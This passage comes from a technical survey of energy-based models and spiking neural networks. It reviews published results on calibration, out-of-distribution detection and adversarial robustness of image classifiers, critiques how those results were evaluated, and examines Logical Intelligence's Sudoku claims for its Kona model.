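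Strong routing to one parent does not prove that it is the right parent. Checking this requires images whose true parts and wholes are known, which ordinary classification datasets do not provide. *SynDaCaTE* (2025) introduced a synthetic dataset of such images to test whether a model can infer wholes from parts. The paper used it to locate the bottleneck in one prominent capsule model, and also found that self-attention, the mechanism used in transformers, was highly effective at this task. The result supports the goal Hinton set in 2011, but self-attention needs neither capsules nor routing by agreement.

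## Energy-based models: from image classifiers to reasoning systems, 2019 to 2026

An energy-based model can use any network that is trained to give realistic inputs low energy and other inputs high energy. Unlike a capsule network, it doesn't need particular groups of neurons to do particular jobs. The idea goes back to Hopfield, who could write down the energy from the list of stored patterns. In the newer models, a deep network computes the energy using millions of trained weights, so it is much harder to explain why one input has lower energy than another.

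### Reading a classifier as an energy

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, started from an ordinary image classifier. It computes a score f_y(x) for each class y, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter to the softmax, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. Grathwohl and colleagues used the overall level, which a classifier normally ignores, to define an energy for the image itself:

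E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_y(x))

An energy-based model gives an image x with energy E(x) the probability p(x) = exp(−E(x)) ÷ Z, where Z is the total of exp(−E) over every possible image. Z is infeasible to compute, but it cancels in the ratio of two images' probabilities.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a score of 5 for cat and 1 for dog. The exponentials of the scores, 148.4 and 2.7, add up to 151.1, and the energy is the negative natural logarithm of that sum, −5.02. A second picture scores 1 for cat and −3 for dog, so its energy is −1.02. The classifier assigns each picture a 98 percent probability of showing a cat. But the first picture's energy is lower by 4, which makes it e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to occur under the model. The second picture might show a shoe that looks slightly more like a cat than a dog.

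Training an ordinary classifier does not give the overall level this meaning. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained the network to maximise log p(y|x) + log p(x), and called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. The first term is the usual classification objective, and the second rewards the network for giving real images a low energy.

### Training by sampling, and why it breaks down

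Lowering the energy of real images isn't enough, since the network could simply lower it everywhere. Training must also raise the energy of images that the model wrongly considers likely, and it has to find them first. JEM does this by starting from random pixels and repeating

x_new = x − (α/2) · ∂E/∂x + noise

Each step changes the image to lower its energy and adds a little randomness. Training lowers the energy of real photographs and raises the energy of the resulting samples, and these two effects roughly cancel once the samples resemble the photographs.

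A single sampling step takes about as much computation as a whole training step of an ordinary classifier. When Grathwohl and colleagues began every sample from scratch, they needed at least 80 steps per update to keep training stable, which took too much computation. They instead kept a store of 10,000 earlier samples, continued some of them for 20 steps at each update, and restarted 5 percent from random pixels. They also reduced the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, although the theory behind the method requires about 1.4 for their α of 2. They acknowledge that this is no longer a valid way to draw samples from the model.

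The balance between the two pushes is fragile because the store occasionally supplies a sample with an unusually high energy. Its gradient can be orders of magnitude larger than those of other samples, and a single update from it can ruin the network. Limiting the gradients or discarding odd samples did not fix this without making the model worse. The models behind the published results "regularly diverged", and the researchers restarted them from saved copies with a different random seed, a lower learning rate or more sampling steps.

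They also noticed that recently started samples in the store almost always looked like frogs, and old ones like cars. The learned energy evidently reflected the sampling procedure as well as the photographs.

### Calibration and foreign images

JEM classified 92.9 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.8 percent with batch normalisation, a common training aid that JEM did not use, and 93.6 percent without it. Joint training itself therefore lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

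On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, Grathwohl and colleagues found that an ordinary network was badly overconfident, while JEM was almost perfectly calibrated. JEM's accuracy was 72.2 percent, two points lower than the ordinary network's. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is always 90 percent confident and right 85 percent of the time has an error of 5 percent. The benefit was modest on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (Yang, Su and Ji, 2022) reports errors of 5.5 percent for an ordinary classifier, 4.2 percent for JEM and 2.04 percent for SADA-JEM, the variant it introduces.

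An estimate of how likely an image is should also help with out-of-distribution detection. Earlier generative models had failed at this. For example, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 usually rated photographs of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the chance that a score ranks a random CIFAR-10 image above a random out-of-distribution one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two rows are from Yang and colleagues, and the rest are from Grathwohl and colleagues.

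| Model and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, probability of the image | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| JEM, energy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, highest class probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, highest class probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SADA-JEM, energy | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

JEM's energy avoided Glow's failure, but on two of the three datasets it did worse than an ordinary classifier's confidence. The result in the fifth row is more damaging: the energy formula, applied to a classifier with no energy training, beats JEM's energy on every dataset. The formula was useful, but JEM's compute-heavy sampling apparently made it less so.

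Yang and colleagues blame the random cropping and padding of training images, which led JEM to treat a wider range of pictures as likely. SADA-JEM uses those alterations only for the classification objective. It also uses a training method that favours weights that still work about as well after small changes, which made training much more stable. SADA-JEM reached 96.1 percent accuracy, compared with 96.2 for an ordinary classifier and 97.2 for an ordinary classifier trained with the same method. The calibration figures don't include that stronger classifier, so some of the improvement in calibration may come from the training method.

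In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) investigated what makes energy-based models able to detect inputs unlike their training data. They trained the models in three ways on photographs, pictures of clothing and tables of measurements. On average, the models scored 12 percent better, 4 percent better or 4 percent worse than normalizing flows, the family that includes Glow, depending on the training method.

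Training with labels had a larger effect. Adding a classification objective improved detection of natural foreign data by about 30 percent on average, although on CIFAR-10 it helped only one of the three methods. It also made detection of artificial inputs, such as noise, about 12 percent worse. When the classification objective was weighted heavily, the estimated probability rose exponentially as inputs moved further from the training data, whereas a detector needs it to fall. Building the energy model on features from an already trained classifier worked better, improving detection by 54 percent on natural foreign data and 11 percent on artificial data. Elflein and colleagues conclude that an energy model trained on raw pixels does not easily learn what an image depicts, and that flows have the same problem.

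### Adversarial robustness, measured again

Grathwohl and colleagues proposed to undo an attack before classifying the image. An adversarial image should be unlikely, so a few sampling steps from it should lead to a more likely image nearby, without the attacker's changes. They tested this defense against an attacker who had access to the gradient through the sampling steps and averaged it over five random runs. They also tried attacks that use no gradients, found them weaker, and concluded that vanishing gradients were not protecting the model.

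In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested JEM with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly.

| Sampling steps first | Reported, ε = 4/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | Reported, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 |
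|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.8 | 42.55 | 19.8 | 6.36 |
| 1 | 67.1 | 45.49 | 41.8 | 8.15 |
| 10 | 72.6 | 47.97 | 47.6 | 9.92 |

At the larger ε, ten sampling steps had seemed to add 28 points of accuracy but actually added fewer than 4. Measured accuracy depended heavily on the attack. A random search without gradients left the ten-step version with 79 percent accuracy, while one of the gradient attacks left it with 12 percent.

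Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, suggest that differentiating through the sampling steps may be of little use to an attacker, because each step already contains a gradient and the attacker therefore needs gradients of gradients. They instead attacked the classifier without sampling and gave the resulting images to the ten-step version, whose accuracy on them was 12.55 percent. The attack through the sampling steps, though ideal in theory, had been weaker than this crude one. The original paper's comparison with gradient-free attacks could not reveal this, because those attacks were weaker still.

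JEM retained some robustness. Its accuracy was about 43 percent at ε = 4/255 with no sampling steps. At 8/255, its accuracy was about 6 percent, while Hill and colleagues reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero.

Hill and colleagues thought ten steps were far too few. They trained a separate small energy model whose samples stayed realistic over long runs, applied 1,500 steps to each image, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. They argued that over so many steps, the noise erases the attacker's changes while the image stays close enough to its original class. They found almost no protection with 100 steps or fewer. With 1,500 steps, averaged over 150 parallel runs, the system kept 54.9 percent accuracy at ε = 8/255 under an attack designed for it, compared with 45.8 percent for standard adversarial training.

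This was a serious attempt at an adaptive evaluation, and testing all 10,000 images took two and a half days on four graphics processors. But to compute gradients, the attack replaced the long sampling run with a simple approximation. Hill and colleagues also say that the sampling is chaotic, so small changes to the input grow during sampling and "informative attack gradients cannot be generated". This closely resembles gradient masking, so 54.9 percent is better read as an upper limit on the system's robustness.

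A later defence of the same type did poorly when re-tested. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that run an optimisation on each image, including a 2021 defence that cleans images with an energy model. The 2021 defence's reported accuracy of 69.71 percent fell to 33.7 percent. The classifier alone scored zero, so the cleaning helped, but it made classification 176 times slower and left the system well behind good adversarially trained networks. The nine defences did not include Hill and colleagues' system.

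### Energy, or practice on altered images?

Reinterpreting a classifier's scores as an energy cannot by itself make the classifier more robust, because its answers stay the same. Any gain must come from the additional training, which is similar to adversarial training. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) compares the two. In adversarial training, an inner search finds the change to an image that most increases the classifier's error, and the network learns from the altered image. JEM's inner search finds images with low energy, and the network learns to raise their energy. Grathwohl and colleagues note the resemblance themselves.

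In a rough comparison of published results at ε = 8/255, JEM without sampling steps kept 6 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, while a standard adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's tests kept 44 percent. The adversarially trained network was about 6 points less accurate than JEM on unaltered images. Training on adversarial images is far more effective against such attacks than the energy objective. The networks also differ in other ways, so these figures don't show what the energy objective would add to a network that already had adversarial training.

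Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, combined adversarial training with joint energy-based training. They say the combination improved robustness, but they report measurements only of the quality of generated images. Testing the robustness claim properly would require four networks of the same design, one trained with neither objective, two with one objective each, and one with both, all facing the same attack.

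Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, write that JEM's sampling does not scale to ImageNet, and instead train their network to remove random noise from images. They make the link to altered images more precise by showing that the gradient an attacker follows is proportional to the difference between two denoised versions of a noisy image, one made with knowledge of its class and one without. The gradient is therefore small if the class hardly affects the network's denoising at low noise. Their model was more robust than a standard classifier, but its energy objective is itself training on noisy images, so this result also cannot separate the effect of the energy objective from that of noisy training images.

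Later variants have kept JEM's calibration benefits and improved its detection of images unlike the training data. Yang and colleagues found that SADA-JEM was about as robust as JEM, and that more sampling steps during training made it less robust. They also say that the computation needed for sampling makes it hard to move from images 32 pixels wide to images 224 pixels wide. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have evaluated these models almost exclusively on images.

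### Energy as a way of reasoning

Yann LeCun has long argued that a machine should reason by searching for a low-energy answer. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), he describes planning as an optimisation in which a system that can predict the results of its actions specifies a goal and searches for actions that lead to it. He says a pure language model writes its answer one token at a time, without such a search. He adds that some newer systems generate many candidate answers with a language model and use a second network to pick the best, which already resembles an energy model choosing among states.

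Energy-Based Transformers, which Gladstone and colleagues introduced in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), build the search for a prediction into the model. An ordinary transformer outputs a prediction directly from a text, whereas an Energy-Based Transformer takes the text and a candidate prediction and outputs the energy of the pair. It starts with a random candidate and repeatedly adjusts it, using the gradient to lower the energy. Suppose the prediction is a single number y and the learned energy is (y − 3)². Starting at 0 with a step size of 0.25, the prediction moves to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.63, while the energy falls from 9 to 0.14. The model can take more steps on a harder prediction, or try several starting points and keep the result with the lowest energy.

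Gladstone and colleagues report that their models improved with more data, parameters and computation at a rate up to 35 percent higher than a strong standard transformer did. On language tasks, extra computation at the time of use also helped their models 29 percent more than it helped the transformer. The higher rate supports a forecast that the new design will outperform the transformer at larger sizes, but it does not show that the design was better at the sizes tested, which were far smaller than leading language models. These figures come from the models' designers. An independent test would have to count the computation used by the repeated gradient steps and give the standard transformer the same total.

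### Kona and the Sudoku comparison

In January 2026 the San Francisco company Logical Intelligence announced Kona 1.0, which it called the first energy-based reasoning model. The company's founder, Eve Bodnia, said that Kona showed "the first credible signs of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). LeCun, whom the same announcement named founding chair of the company's technical research board, said that its work made possible "a new breed of more reliable AI systems".

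*Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (Logical Intelligence, 2026) describes the design of Kona. Kona produces a whole chain of reasoning at once, as lists of numbers rather than words, and assigns the chain an energy. It then uses the energy's gradient to revise the parts that seem wrong. The company's main claim about transparency is that Kona can also score partial answers, which would show "what is broken and where", down to the step that introduced a contradiction. The post gives no measurements of how often Kona finds the right step.

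The evidence offered was a public Sudoku contest. In *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (Logical Intelligence, 2026), the company reports that Kona solved 96.2 percent of hard puzzles in an average of 313 milliseconds. Rival language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, together solved 2 percent, and the best, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9 percent. Kona solved nearly 13,000 puzzles for about $4 in computing time, while the language models cost about $11,000.

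The language models could not run code. Logical Intelligence says that they would otherwise have written a short program to try digits and backtrack, which would have tested their programming rather than their reasoning. That is a fair reason if the question is what a model can do unaided. But the contest left out the method most people would use on a computer, a conventional Sudoku program, which solves these puzzles reliably and with little computation, so the result gives a buyer no reason to prefer Kona to ordinary software.

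The larger problem is that Kona was prepared for Sudoku and the general language models were not, although the company calls the contest a comparison of architectures. The company says it "had Kona learn to solve sudoku" and that Kona learned the rules without training on solved puzzles, but it does not say what data Kona learned from. In a separate experiment, Kona learned from grids with half of the solution hidden. A matched baseline would be an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same Sudoku data.

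Visitors to the company's website could watch the contest, and anyone can check a finished Sudoku grid in a minute, so there is good evidence that Kona solves Sudoku. But the contest doesn't let outsiders check how Kona found a solution, or whether its energy pointed to the faulty cells along the way. The company's posts don't disclose the network's size or training data. Success at Sudoku also doesn't show that Kona can manage industrial control systems, even if the company is right that a model that fails at Sudoku can't.

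### Does a low energy explain an answer?

For Sudoku, a person could write an energy function by hand that counts the pairs of equal digits in each row, column and box. If the count is 2, a reader can explain the score by listing the two clashes. But this count can be misleading for a partial answer. If an empty cell's row, column and box together already contain all nine digits, no digit fits in that cell and the puzzle can't be solved, yet the count is still zero if no row, column or box contains a repeat. A useful score for partial answers must reflect such dead ends, so it has to be learned, and a learned score can't be explained by listing clashes.

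The energy does have a gradient, which may well point to the mistake. Researchers can compute the same kind of gradient for any network, but whether it finds the true cause has to be tested. One could take correct solutions, insert a known error in each, and count how often the gradient points to that error rather than to another part whose change would also lower the energy. Kona reasons in lists of numbers, which people would first have to translate.

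An image model's ranking of pictures can reveal little on its own. Grathwohl and colleagues sorted generated pictures by the likelihood JEM assigned them. The top 100 were all cars, and within a class the highest-ranked pictures had a centred object on a white background. They found these patterns by inspecting the sorted pictures, since the energies alone did not show that backgrounds mattered.

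A machine-checked proof gives a different kind of assurance from a learned energy. The proof is written as a sequence of steps in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. This check does not depend on what found the proof, so the theorem can be trusted even if an unreliable model produced it. A learned energy is a network's output, and it can be low for a wrong answer. Kona solved 13,000 puzzles, or 96.2 percent, which means it failed on about 500. The company does not say how many of the failed grids had a low energy.

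Logical Intelligence sells Kona, an energy-based model, and Aleph, an agent that produces machine-checkable proofs and can use Kona, language models and other tools. The company describes its market as applications where behaviour must be "provably correct rather than statistically likely". It reports that Aleph achieved a near-perfect score on PutnamBench, a set of hard mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check. Without an ablation that removes Kona, that score does not show how much the energy model contributed. The guarantee comes from the proof checker and covers only what someone has stated formally. For a factory controller, an engineer must still make sure that the formal statement describes safe behaviour.

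## Spiking networks: readable activity and resistance to attack, 1997 to 2026

The units of a spiking network send one another brief, identical pulses called spikes, as most nerve cells do, whereas the units of an energy-based model pass ordinary numbers. A spiking unit can therefore convey information only through the number and timing of its spikes. In *Networks of Spiking Neurons* (1997), Wolfgang Maass called these networks the third generation of neural network models and showed that they can compute some functions with far fewer neurons than earlier kinds. Researchers still pursue them mainly to save energy, because a chip built for spikes does little work while a neuron is silent. Some also argue that spikes make a network's activity readable, and many argue that they make the network harder to fool.

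### A neuron that ignores small changes

The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a running value V, called the membrane potential after the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. At every time step, part of the old potential leaks away and the neuron adds new input. One common version is

V(t+1) = λ · V(t) + (1 − λ) · I(t+1)

Here λ, the decay, is the share of the old potential that remains, and I is the weighted sum of the incoming signals. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and V returns to zero.

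Suppose the decay is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the input is always 1.5. After one step the potential is 0.75, which is below the threshold. After the second it is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.125, so the neuron spikes and its potential resets to 0. It therefore spikes every second step. With an input of 1.6, the potential is 0.8 and then 1.2, so the neuron still spikes every second step. The next layer receives the same spikes in both cases, so the 0.1 change in input does not affect it.

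This is the intuition behind the robustness claim, and it holds for every constant input from about 1.34 to just under 2. But at 2, the neuron reaches its threshold in a single step and sends twice as many spikes, so a change from 1.99 to 2.00 has a far larger effect than one from 1.5 to 1.6. The neuron suppresses small changes in the middle of a range and magnifies them at the edges. An attacker can choose changes that push many neurons over an edge at once.

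The same steps cause trouble for anyone who needs a gradient. Between the edges the output doesn't respond to the input, so the gradient is zero, and at an edge the output jumps and has no gradient at all. Training would be impossible without a workaround. The usual one is a surrogate gradient, a smooth stand-in for the derivative of a spike. The network still computes with real spikes, but when the training procedure works backwards through the layers, it pretends that each neuron responds gradually near its threshold. With a threshold of 1, one popular stand-in is a triangle:

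g(V) = (1/γ²) · max(0, γ − |V − 1|)

The number γ sets the triangle's width. For a neuron with a potential of 0.75, a wide triangle (γ = 1) gives a gradient of 0.75, while a narrow one (γ = 0.2) gives zero, because the potential is more than 0.2 from the threshold. A wide triangle gives nearly every neuron a gradient but approximates the real step less accurately than a narrow one, which leaves most neurons without a gradient. Designers pick a width that trains well, but the resulting gradients may be a poor guide for an attack.

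### What a spike record shows

At each step, a neuron in a spiking network either fires or does not, so the network's activity can be recorded as a list that looks easy to read. Nikola Kasabov of Auckland University of Technology built a system around inspecting such activity, which he introduced in *NeuCube* (2014). NeuCube is designed for recordings of brain activity such as EEG, which measures electrical signals on the scalp. It turns changes in each signal into spikes and feeds them into a three-dimensional block of spiking neurons, laid out as a rough map of the brain. Connections in the block strengthen or weaken according to the order in which neurons fire, without using labels. A separate part then learns to classify the activity.

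Kasabov claimed that inspecting the trained block can reveal relationships in space and time hidden in the data, and that the models tolerate noise and make results easier to interpret. His evidence in that paper was a case study in which NeuCube classified EEG recordings more accurately than standard methods.

Unlike in most networks, a neuron's position has a meaning that the designer assigned before training, so a person can describe a strong chain of connections as a path between two brain regions. But the chain reflects what the block has learned about the signals, and the classifier may depend on something else. To show that the path explains a classification, researchers would have to remove it and compare the effect with that of removing random connections, because accuracy on EEG recordings alone can't show this.

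Other researchers treat spiking networks as opaque and have built tools to explain them. *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks Using Inter-Spike Intervals* (Kim and Panda, 2021) draws a heatmap for each time step from the neurons that fire in quick succession. *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combines spike times with the network's weights to score how much each input contributed to a decision. Both are post hoc tools of the kind that ordinary networks need.

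Nguyen and colleagues also found that their explanations improved when they accounted for spikes that did not occur. For example, if a neuron that normally suppresses another stays silent and the second neuron fires, the silence is part of the reason. A list of spikes would show that the second neuron fired but omit the first neuron's silence.

The record also omits the potentials. In the example above, inputs of 1.5 and 1.6 leave identical records, although the neuron's potential was 1.125 in one case and 1.2 in the other. A reader can't tell from the spikes how close a neuron came to behaving differently, which is what matters for robustness. Without the weights, a reader can see that two neurons fired one after the other but not whether the first helped make the second fire.

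Large spiking networks are also hard to read because even sparse activity can contain too many spikes for a person to read as a list. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, counted the spikes in an image classifier with 276,992 neurons and eight time steps. Each small photograph produced about 276,000 spikes on average, out of a possible 2.2 million, which is sparse by the field's standards.

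The order of the spikes may hardly matter, though it seems the most distinctive part of the record. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Bu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) took trained networks and randomly shuffled the times at which each neuron fired, keeping its number of spikes the same. On CIFAR-10, accuracy never fell by a full percentage point, and one network did slightly better. Even on data from an event camera, which reports changes in brightness as they happen, accuracy fell only from 77.0 to 75.4 percent.

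In these classifiers, the number of spikes carried nearly all of the information. With eight time steps, that number is between 0 and 8, so each neuron resembles an ordinary unit with coarsely rounded output. A neuron with rounded output can still respond to several unrelated things, and such neurons are the main reason ordinary networks are hard to read. The shuffling result does not apply to NeuCube, whose data and learning rule both depend on time, but it is a reason not to explain an image classifier by the order in which its neurons fire.

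### The case for inherent robustness

*Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020) gave two reasons to expect spiking networks to resist adversarial examples, and later papers still cite this argument. Turning an image into spikes discards fine differences between pixel values, and the neurons respond in steps, as in the example above.

They compared three versions of each network. The first was an ordinary network, and the second, a converted network, kept its weights but replaced its units with spiking neurons, with thresholds chosen so that the spike rates imitated the original outputs. The converted network needed 2,500 time steps. The third was a converted network trained further with surrogate gradients, which reduced the number of steps to 100 or 200. All three had the same architecture, and their accuracy on unaltered images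 differed by at most 2.7 points, so the ordinary network was a reasonable baseline.

The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly under a seven-step gradient attack with ε = 8/255. VGG5, ResNet20 and VGG11 are standard image architectures.

| Architecture and data | Attack computed on | Ordinary | Converted | Trained with spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | the network itself | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
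| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | a separate ordinary network | 9.3 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | the network itself | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | a separate ordinary network | 41.5 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | the network itself | 8.5 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | a separate ordinary network | 15.6 | 15.8 | 16.5 |

The spike-trained network did best in every comparison that tested all three versions on the same attack images, made using a separate ordinary network. It led by 0.9 to 6.7 points. When the attacker used the target network itself to make the images, the spike-trained network led by 2 or 3 points on CIFAR-10 but trailed the ordinary network on CIFAR-100. None of the networks was robust to this second kind of attack.

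Converted networks resisted attack no better than ordinary ones, so spikes alone were not enough to protect a network. Sharmin and colleagues attributed this to the number of time steps. The random spikes that encode a pixel average out to almost exactly its original value over thousands of steps, but only roughly over 50 or 100. Cutting the steps from 150 to 50 raised a spike-trained network's accuracy under a single-step attack by about 5 points and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 1.4 points. Making the neurons leak faster, by lowering the decay λ to 0.95, also raised accuracy under attack by 3 to 6 points.

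They also passed an image and an altered copy through a single layer of neurons. The difference between the two measured 0.6 before the layer, 0.6 after ordinary ReLU units and 0.3 after spiking neurons. This is only suggestive, because the paper doesn't report the size of the image signal itself. If the spiking neurons halve that too, the difference reaching the next layer is as large as before relative to the image.

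One of Sharmin and colleagues' own results should have made them more cautious. Attacks computed on a spike-trained network left a separate ordinary network with 13.8 percent accuracy, while attacks computed on another ordinary network left it with 4.7 percent. They concluded that attacks from ordinary networks are stronger, but part of the reason may be that the surrogate gradient was a poor guide for computing attacks on the spiking network. If so, the direct attacks on the spiking networks were also too weak, and these networks' small leads in the table are weak evidence that they resist attacks better.

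### Stronger tests in 2023 and 2025

Bu and colleagues built a better attack by exploiting the fact that spike timing matters little. They treated each neuron as a unit with a single output, its average firing rate, instead of tracing the gradient back through every spike at every time step. On an eleven-layer network for CIFAR-10, the success rate of a one-step attack (the share of images for which it produced a wrong answer) rose from 86.3 to 93.7 percent.

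Bu and colleagues then trained an ordinary network of the same architecture, with its outputs rounded to a limited set of values, and six spiking networks with different decays. Under the older attack, the spiking networks' results fluctuated around the ordinary network's. Under the new one, all six were easier to fool than the ordinary network. They concluded that these spiking neurons give no advantage against adversarial attacks, whatever their decay. This part of the study used only a one-step attack, but repeated attacks on similar spiking networks succeeded on more than 99 percent of images, so any advantage would be too small to matter.

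Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, started from the fact that a network uses its surrogate gradient only in training, so an attacker can use a different one. They trained one network with a narrow surrogate and attacked it with several others. A one-step attack succeeded on 29 percent of images with the network's own surrogate and on 80 percent with one fitted to the spread of its membrane potentials. Anyone who tested the network only with its own surrogate would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

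The difference was also large for an adversarially trained network. A repeated attack at ε = 8/255 succeeded 28 percent of the time with the surrogate from training and 62 percent with the fitted one. A single failed attack proves little about a network's resistance. In an extreme case, the firing-rate attack of 2023 succeeded on only 2.84 percent of images against a spiking transformer for ImageNet. Attacks with the ordinary surrogate succeeded on 99.89 percent, and attacks with the fitted one succeeded on all of them.

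### The test of 2026

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough of these tests in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. They focused on networks with adversarial training, since networks without it fail under almost any repeated attack. Most of their networks had nineteen layers and four time steps, and were trained on images from a five-step attack with ε = 8/255.

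Wang and colleagues changed how the test computes gradients and how it uses them to search. Earlier attacks used one surrogate curve for every neuron, but neurons differ in how far they are from their threshold, and this distance also varies with the image and the time step. A curve narrow enough to be accurate for one neuron gives no gradient for another. Wang and colleagues proved a bound relating the curve's width to the average loss of gradient, and used it to set each neuron's curve separately during the attack. They also adapted the search to gradients that remain somewhat inaccurate.

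The table shows success rates in percent on CIFAR-10. The standard search is the one used for ordinary networks, run for 100 steps. In the last row, the images entered the network as random spikes, and the attack used 50 steps and averaged gradients over ten random draws.

| Type of neuron | Training surrogate, standard search | New gradient, standard search | New gradient, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
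| Leaky | 75.38 | 84.06 | 88.44 |
| Without leak | 75.38 | 86.51 | 90.47 |
| Parallel | 78.49 | 97.25 | 98.56 |
| Leaky, random input | 59.55 | 60.70 | 62.84 |

The parallel neuron has no reset and combines the input from all time steps at once. It looked about as robust as the others under the standard test but turned out to have almost no robustness, a result Wang and colleagues call false robustness. Slightly earlier, other researchers had derived an attack from the equations of the leaky neuron. That attack succeeded on only 45 percent of the parallel network's images, apparently because its assumptions did not fit the parallel neuron.

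In the ablations, the new search made no difference with the old gradient, and the attack's success rate stayed at 75.11 percent. Keeping one curve for all neurons but choosing its width to suit the attack raised the rate to 84.04 percent, and fitting the curve to each neuron raised it to 88.44 percent. About two thirds of the gain on this network therefore came from replacing the curve used in training, a change any earlier evaluator could have made.

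Earlier evaluations also stopped too soon. Under the standard search with 100 steps, the firing-rate attack of 2023 (63.94 percent) and the fitted surrogate of 2025 (69.31 percent) both did worse than the plain training surrogate. Their designers had reported the opposite. Wang and colleagues point out that the earlier comparisons used ten steps, so the newer methods may only have made faster progress at the start. With the new gradient, the network's error didn't begin to level off until around 1,000 steps. Even 88 percent is therefore probably an underestimate, and a different setting of the same method reached 89.3.

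The size of the effect varied. On networks for CIFAR-100, the new test succeeded on 93 percent of images, compared with 88 percent for the standard test. On a network trained on event-camera data with a different form of adversarial training, the rate rose only from 34.2 to 36.8 percent. The conclusion that researchers had overestimated robustness is well supported for CIFAR-10 but less so for event data.

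The paper includes no ordinary network, so it can't show whether spiking networks are more or less robust than ordinary ones. As a rough comparison, an attack success rate of 88 percent leaves at most 12 percent of images classified correctly, while the standard adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's tests kept 44 percent at the same ε. That network was larger and more accurate to begin with. Wang and colleagues suggest that training is another cause, because adversarial training of spiking networks relies on the same weak attacks and so teaches the networks to resist only poor adversarial examples.

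### A defence that shrinks the gradient

Some researchers still believe that spiking networks are inherently robust, despite these results. In *MPD-SGR*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) assume that spiking networks have an "intrinsic robustness advantage" and propose to increase it with a training penalty that keeps membrane potentials out of the range where the surrogate gradient is above zero. This penalty closely resembles Nayebi and Ganguli's 2017 saturation penalty, which made gradients vanish without making the network robust.

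Without adversarial training, Jiang and colleagues' network kept 20.55 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a seven-step attack at ε = 8/255, compared with 8.55 percent for the best earlier defence. With adversarial training, the figures were 33.38 and 29.52 percent. They argue that the gain isn't due to masked gradients, because attacks computed on a separate network were weaker than direct ones. The opposite result would have been a sign of masking, but a defence can mask gradients without showing that sign.

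The defence plausibly brings some real benefit, because a neuron whose potential is far from its threshold needs a larger push to change its output. The defended network also did better under random noise, which involves no gradient. On CIFAR-100 with strong noise, it kept 53 percent accuracy, compared with 47 percent for the best earlier defence. But training could also satisfy the penalty by stretching all potentials, which would enlarge the effect of any disturbance as much as it enlarged the distance to the threshold. An attack with curves fitted to each neuron, like that of Wang and colleagues, would be a natural test, because the defence works by moving potentials out of the range that a fixed curve covers.

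### Random input

The last row of the Wang table is the strongest evidence that part of the 2020 claim holds up. That network used Poisson encoding, in which each pixel produces a spike at each time step with a probability equal to its brightness, so a pixel of brightness 0.7 spikes on about seven steps in ten. The best attack in the study succeeded on 63.6 percent of images for this network, compared with 88.4 percent for the network that received the pixel values directly. Results from the other tests are consistent with this. None of the attacks that Lun and colleagues tried on a network with random input succeeded on more than 42.3 percent of images, although the network had no adversarial training.

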